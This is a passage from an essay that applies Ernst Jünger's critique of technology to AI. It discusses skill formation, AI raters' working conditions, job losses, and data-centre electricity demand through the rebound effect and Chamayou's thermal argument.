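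*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, addresses whether reviewers keep the skill to review. In the experiment, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and a random half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the ability a reviewer needs most. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was small and brief, and it measured how people learn a new skill, so it cannot show that experienced engineers lose an old one. Unlike a weaver at a loom, the engineers could also choose how to use their tool, and those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who simply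 had it write the code.

People who check AI outputs for a living have less control over their work. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (The Guardian, September 2025) describes contract workers who rate chatbot answers, some with about ten minutes for each task. One had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert. Like the factory hand Jünger described, she could be assigned anywhere in the work plan. These individual accounts do not establish how common such conditions are.

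Software also manages people in ordinary jobs, by handing out tasks, monitoring speed or scoring performance. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (February 2025). About 90% of the American managers said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition includes fairly simple programs. About a quarter of the managers were concerned that they could not follow the tools' logic. Jünger would have recognised this, since he thought the people in charge did not direct the process either. But the gap between America and Japan, which are both highly mechanised, suggests that firms have a good deal of choice about how they manage people.

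### Jobs lost, created and never offered

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 (*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, HRD America, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally dismiss well over a million people a month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce, and a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or replace workers with AI without saying so.

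Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The two figures should not be subtracted, because the first is a total of dismissals over three and a half years and the second is a number of jobs at one time. Still, this is the kind of shift Jünger described, with labour saved in the office and needed again to build the apparatus. But the new jobs seldom go to the people who were dismissed, since a graphic designer does not become an electrician in a month. The builders also leave when the data centre is finished.

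Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a smaller shift of the same kind in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a study of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time and had no measurable effect on pay or hours. They also created new tasks for 8.4% of the workers, including teachers who now had to check homework for chatbot use.

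AI may be keeping some young people from being hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones (16% in the November 2025 revision). Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

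One objection is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists answer it by comparing occupations within the same firm, which rules out a shock that hits a whole company, but not one that makes companies drop junior programmers in particular. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no general disruption. The mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. Both studies could be right, because a loss among people in their early twenties in a few occupations would barely alter the mix for the whole country. Both also rely on data that end in 2025, when models could do much less than they can now.

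### An apparatus without workers

In Jünger's account, workers suffer because the apparatus needs labour and uses it up as it uses up ore. Full automation would remove that need. Wired reported in September 2025 that, according to internal documents, a contractor was using the people who rate Google's AI to train a system to rate the answers automatically. If the plan works, the raters will no longer face the ten-minute deadline, but they will also lose their jobs.

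In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers with tractors stopped breeding horses rather than working them harder or at a forced, even pace. Jünger writes about farm machinery, but his theory doesn't account for this kind of harm, because he believed that labour saved in one place always reappears in another. He comes closest in a sentence quoted in The European Conservative, where he writes that if people rationalised purely for the sake of rationalising, there would be no reason not to kill the helpless, the sick and the aged. His hypothetical is about people who cannot work, but with full automation it would apply to healthy adults too.

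Weavers depended on the loom, but they could also stop it by going on strike. This gave unions much of their power to shorten the working day. Workers whom nobody needs would lose that power, along with some of their influence over governments.

People who lost their jobs to automation would at least have time. Jünger's distinction between leisure and time off is more useful here than against the figures for working hours. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The unemployed had all day to read, yet loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years. They were also poor and anxious, so their behaviour does not show what people would do with free time and a secure income.

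Whether they had that income would depend on who owned the machines. There is a case for Jünger's indifference to ownership as long as somebody has to serve the apparatus. But his proletarian has "nothing but his bare working capacity", and full automation would make that worthless, so whether he could afford to eat would depend on who owned the machines.

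## Resource consumption and the energy demand of AI

Jünger argues that technology uses up ore and coal as well as workers, and he calls such extraction without renewal "pillage." A coal company cannot avoid pillaging, unlike foresters who fell no more than grows back.

In the chapter that varapanno reprints, Jünger describes a cotton mill, a foundry, a sawmill and a power station, and finds that they all give the same impression of hunger. He says that vineyards and orchards cheer people because they suggest gifts, whereas machines only take. Jünger builds an argument on this poetic observation, but it proves nothing, since machines do not feel hunger.

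Coal mining illustrates Jünger's argument. Engines burn coal without replacing it, so coal becomes scarce, or at least harder to reach. Scarcity forces the owners to rationalise by buying an engine that gets more work out of each tonne. Jünger holds that the better engine also consumes more, so the coal runs down faster and the next shortage comes sooner. Each round looks like an advance in "production", which he calls a euphemism for consumption.

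Jünger finds the same pattern in farming. Artificial fertiliser is an advance because it keeps overworked land producing crops, but it is also a sign of want, because people could no longer feed themselves without it. The dependence is real, though the ancestors he credits with a free choice of food went hungry when a harvest failed.

Jünger expects the objection that new inventions, rather than shortages, make old machines obsolete, and answers that this confuses cause and effect. Historically, shortages have prompted some inventions but not others. British ironmasters turned to coke in the eighteenth century partly because charcoal had become expensive, which fits his account. But no shortage of vacuum tubes led Bell Laboratories to develop the transistor.

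### Whether machines can yield a surplus

Jünger supports the argument with a premise from physics: "even the smallest mechanical process consumes more energy than it produces". He infers that all these processes together cannot create abundance.

The premise is true of energy conversion. An electric motor turns only part of its electrical energy into motion and loses the rest as heat, and no machine creates energy. But a society needs to know how much energy it obtains for each unit it uses in the process. If an oil well yields 10 units for every unit used in extraction, 9 are left to heat houses or drive looms.

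Jünger could reply that the 9 units come out of a stock that the well is emptying. He would be right, but that argument is about depletion, not losses in the machine. It is the more serious of the two, because as the easy deposits run out, the return for each unit invested may fall from 10 units to 2, so that half the output goes back into extraction. At a return of 1, the well provides no net energy, however much oil remains underground.

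The premise that technology takes in more energy than it gives back applies equally to a vineyard, since a vine stores only a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on it. Unlike a mine, a vineyard draws on a source that is renewed every day, and so does a solar panel. A modern panel typically generates as much energy as was used to make it within a few years, and it works for 25 or more. Many of the first cotton mills ran on water wheels, so even the power loom did not need coal. Jünger's claim that technology can exist and spread only through destruction therefore fits the age of fossil fuels better than it fits machines in general.

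Renewable power still needs copper, silver and lithium, and mining them is pillage in the strict sense. But carrying electricity does not use up a copper cable. The metal can be melted down and reused, although recycling takes energy and always loses some of it. With renewable energy, Jünger's argument therefore becomes one about materials and land, where depletion is slower and partly reversible.

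### Ecological readers and *The Limits to Growth*

Environmental activists took up the book long after it first appeared. Jünger's biographer Andreas Geyer writes that it became a secret Bible in some of their circles. Jünger joined the cause himself, founding the journal *Scheidewege* ("Crossroads") with Max Himmelheber in 1971. In 1998 the Berliner Zeitung described the book as right-wing prehistory of the German Greens and compared its conclusions with those of *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

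That report, which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In its standard run, industry has to put more and more capital into obtaining resources as they run down, until too little capital is left to maintain the factories and output collapses in the twenty-first century. This is close to Jünger's loop. But in the model, growth on a finite planet caused the collapse, and limits on population and capital prevented it in other runs. Jünger blamed a way of thinking and offered no comparable remedy.

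Neither book provides a way to predict when scarcity will arrive. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would rise in price over the next ten years, but after adjusting for inflation, all five became cheaper. The bet shows that heavy extraction can go on for years without the shortage that Jünger's loop requires. It does not refute the idea of limits, because Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

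### When efficiency increases consumption

Jünger's example of a better machine produces three times as much as the previous model and consumes correspondingly more. This confuses output with consumption. A loom that weaves three times as much cloth with the same fuel uses three times the yarn, but only a third of the fuel per metre. A mill that switched to such looms could also keep only a third as many and weave as much as before. Whether total consumption rises depends on how much more cloth people buy, which Jünger does not discuss.

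In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical steam engines would increase coal consumption, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Economists now use the term "rebound effect" for the part of an efficiency saving that is lost to greater use, and "Jevons paradox" for cases where use grows so much that total consumption rises.

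Let *e* be the energy needed for one task, and suppose that the price of the task is proportional to *e* and that demand has a constant price elasticity ε. The number of tasks then varies as e^(−ε), so total energy use varies as e × e^(−ε) = e^(1−ε). When *e* falls, total energy use falls if ε is below 1, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises if ε is above 1.

If energy per task falls to a third and use rises fivefold, total energy consumption rises by two thirds. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, use would rise by only 73% and total consumption would fall by 42%. The rebound would cancel part of the saving, but most of it would remain.

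Jünger's rule that rationalisation increases consumption therefore holds only in some markets. Data centres are a counterexample. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, using only 6% more electricity.

### The electricity that AI uses

That period of flat consumption is over. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030. A newer IEA scenario, based on governments' stated policies, puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

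The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025. The IEA expects this to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would thus rise from 1.7% to about 3%, and they would account for about a tenth of the growth in demand. The data centre figures include ordinary computing such as e-mail and web hosting. Data centres built for AI increased their consumption by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030.

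The equipment is multiplying even faster. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Operators bought more computing power even though they got more agent work out of each unit.

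The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach a capacity of 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Sites do not always run at capacity, but if the hardware at New Carlisle ran at full power all year, it would use about 9 TWh, or 2% of what all data centres used in 2025.

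A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven in one second. A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much. As a median, the figure does not reflect the heaviest requests, and it excludes the energy used to train the model. Google's data centres nevertheless used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

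### Whether this is a rebound

The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If people had used AI only for the same kinds of task, they would have had to perform fifteen times as many in 2025 as in 2024 for the energy consumption of AI data centres to grow by half.

Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. The electricity that data centres use today is enough to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The growth in energy demand comes from video, long chains of reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than plain text.

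Falling prices must be part of the reason. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. The formula above assumes that price follows energy, but most of the cost of AI is for other things, chiefly chips and buildings. If electricity made up a tenth of the price, cutting energy per task to a third would lower the task's price by less than 7%. Better chips and software reduce energy use and other costs at the same time, so it is hard to tell which saving led to the extra use.

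Some of the extra use has little to do with price. The main providers reported that their active users tripled in a year, and many of the new users came because the models had improved. In 2023, nobody could buy an agent that would do a day's programming. The figures support Jünger's expectation that consumption grows as machines become more efficient, but they do not show how much of the growth came from efficiency.

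Shortages in AI computing also support Jünger's idea that scarcity forces rationalisation. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The IEA reports long waits for grid connections and a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips, which it expects to last at least until the end of 2027. These constraints give developers a strong reason to do more with each chip. But they exist because factories and power companies cannot build quickly enough, so they can be overcome, unlike the exhaustion of a mine.

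### Chamayou's second Jevons paradox

Grégoire Chamayou, in *Thermal contradictions of electronic capital* (2026), finds another paradox in *The Coal Question*. Steam engines allowed miners to dig deeper, but deep mines are hot. Jevons mentions a Cornish mine at 43 to 49°C where the men worked almost naked, doused with cold water, for no more than twenty minutes at a time. Ventilation costs rose with depth, so a mine would become unprofitable long before digging became physically impossible. Chamayou derives a general rule from this, that growing technical capacity can change its surroundings until the cost of coping with them ends the growth.

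According to Chamayou, chips are now in the position of the miners. A rack of servers used to give off 3 to 5 kilowatts of heat, but AI racks routinely reach 20 to 50, and some exceed 100. Fans cannot keep up because the power they need rises with roughly the cube of their speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Operators are therefore turning to liquid cooling, including immersing whole components.

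Computer makers have met this obstacle before. Transistors ran cooler than vacuum tubes, so engineers packed them more tightly until heat became a problem again. In the early 1990s manufacturers switched to a cooler type of transistor, and by 2004 Intel had hit what it called a "thermal wall". Each cooler component allowed denser machines that eventually gave off more heat than earlier ones. This is a better example of Jünger's loop than his own trebling machine, because an obstacle forces an improvement that then brings the obstacle back in a larger form.

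The economic half of the argument is less convincing. British coal output kept rising for almost fifty years after Jevons wrote. South African gold miners now work more than three kilometres down, in air cooled with ice, because the gold is worth the expense. Chamayou says cooling takes up to 40% of data centres' power. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that cooling and all other overheads together take about 17% of peak power at large cloud companies and about 29% elsewhere. Cooling on that scale is a considerable expense, but it would stop the expansion only if customers valued the computing very little. Chamayou leaves open whether the present limit will hold.

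### Small shares, cleaner power and savings elsewhere

Data centres can strain the grid or water supply of the towns where they are built, even if they use little of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* calls a 3% share limited, which is the simplest reply to the alarm about AI, but a world average doesn't show local shortages. Chamayou reports the slogan "We can't drink data" from a protest against a New Mexico data centre in November 2025.

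Cleaner supply is a stronger reply to Jünger because it addresses pillage directly. Renewables and nuclear power are expected to provide about half of the world's electricity by 2030 and, together with natural gas, to cover all the additional demand, according to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. But gas is not renewable, and American developers who cannot wait for a grid connection are installing gas turbines on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also projects that emissions from data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the electricity sector's total.

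AI may also save energy elsewhere, for instance by tuning industrial processes or making better use of existing power lines. The IEA estimates that known applications could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume. That is over three and a half times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. The estimate assumes that companies overcome the obstacles to adoption, but energy companies told the IEA they lack the necessary digital skills.

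A factory that saves energy can also sell more cheaply and produce more, so the same rebound could reduce these savings. The IEA separately estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel between a third and all of the savings. In its analysis, energy policy and energy technology affect demand much more than this growth does.
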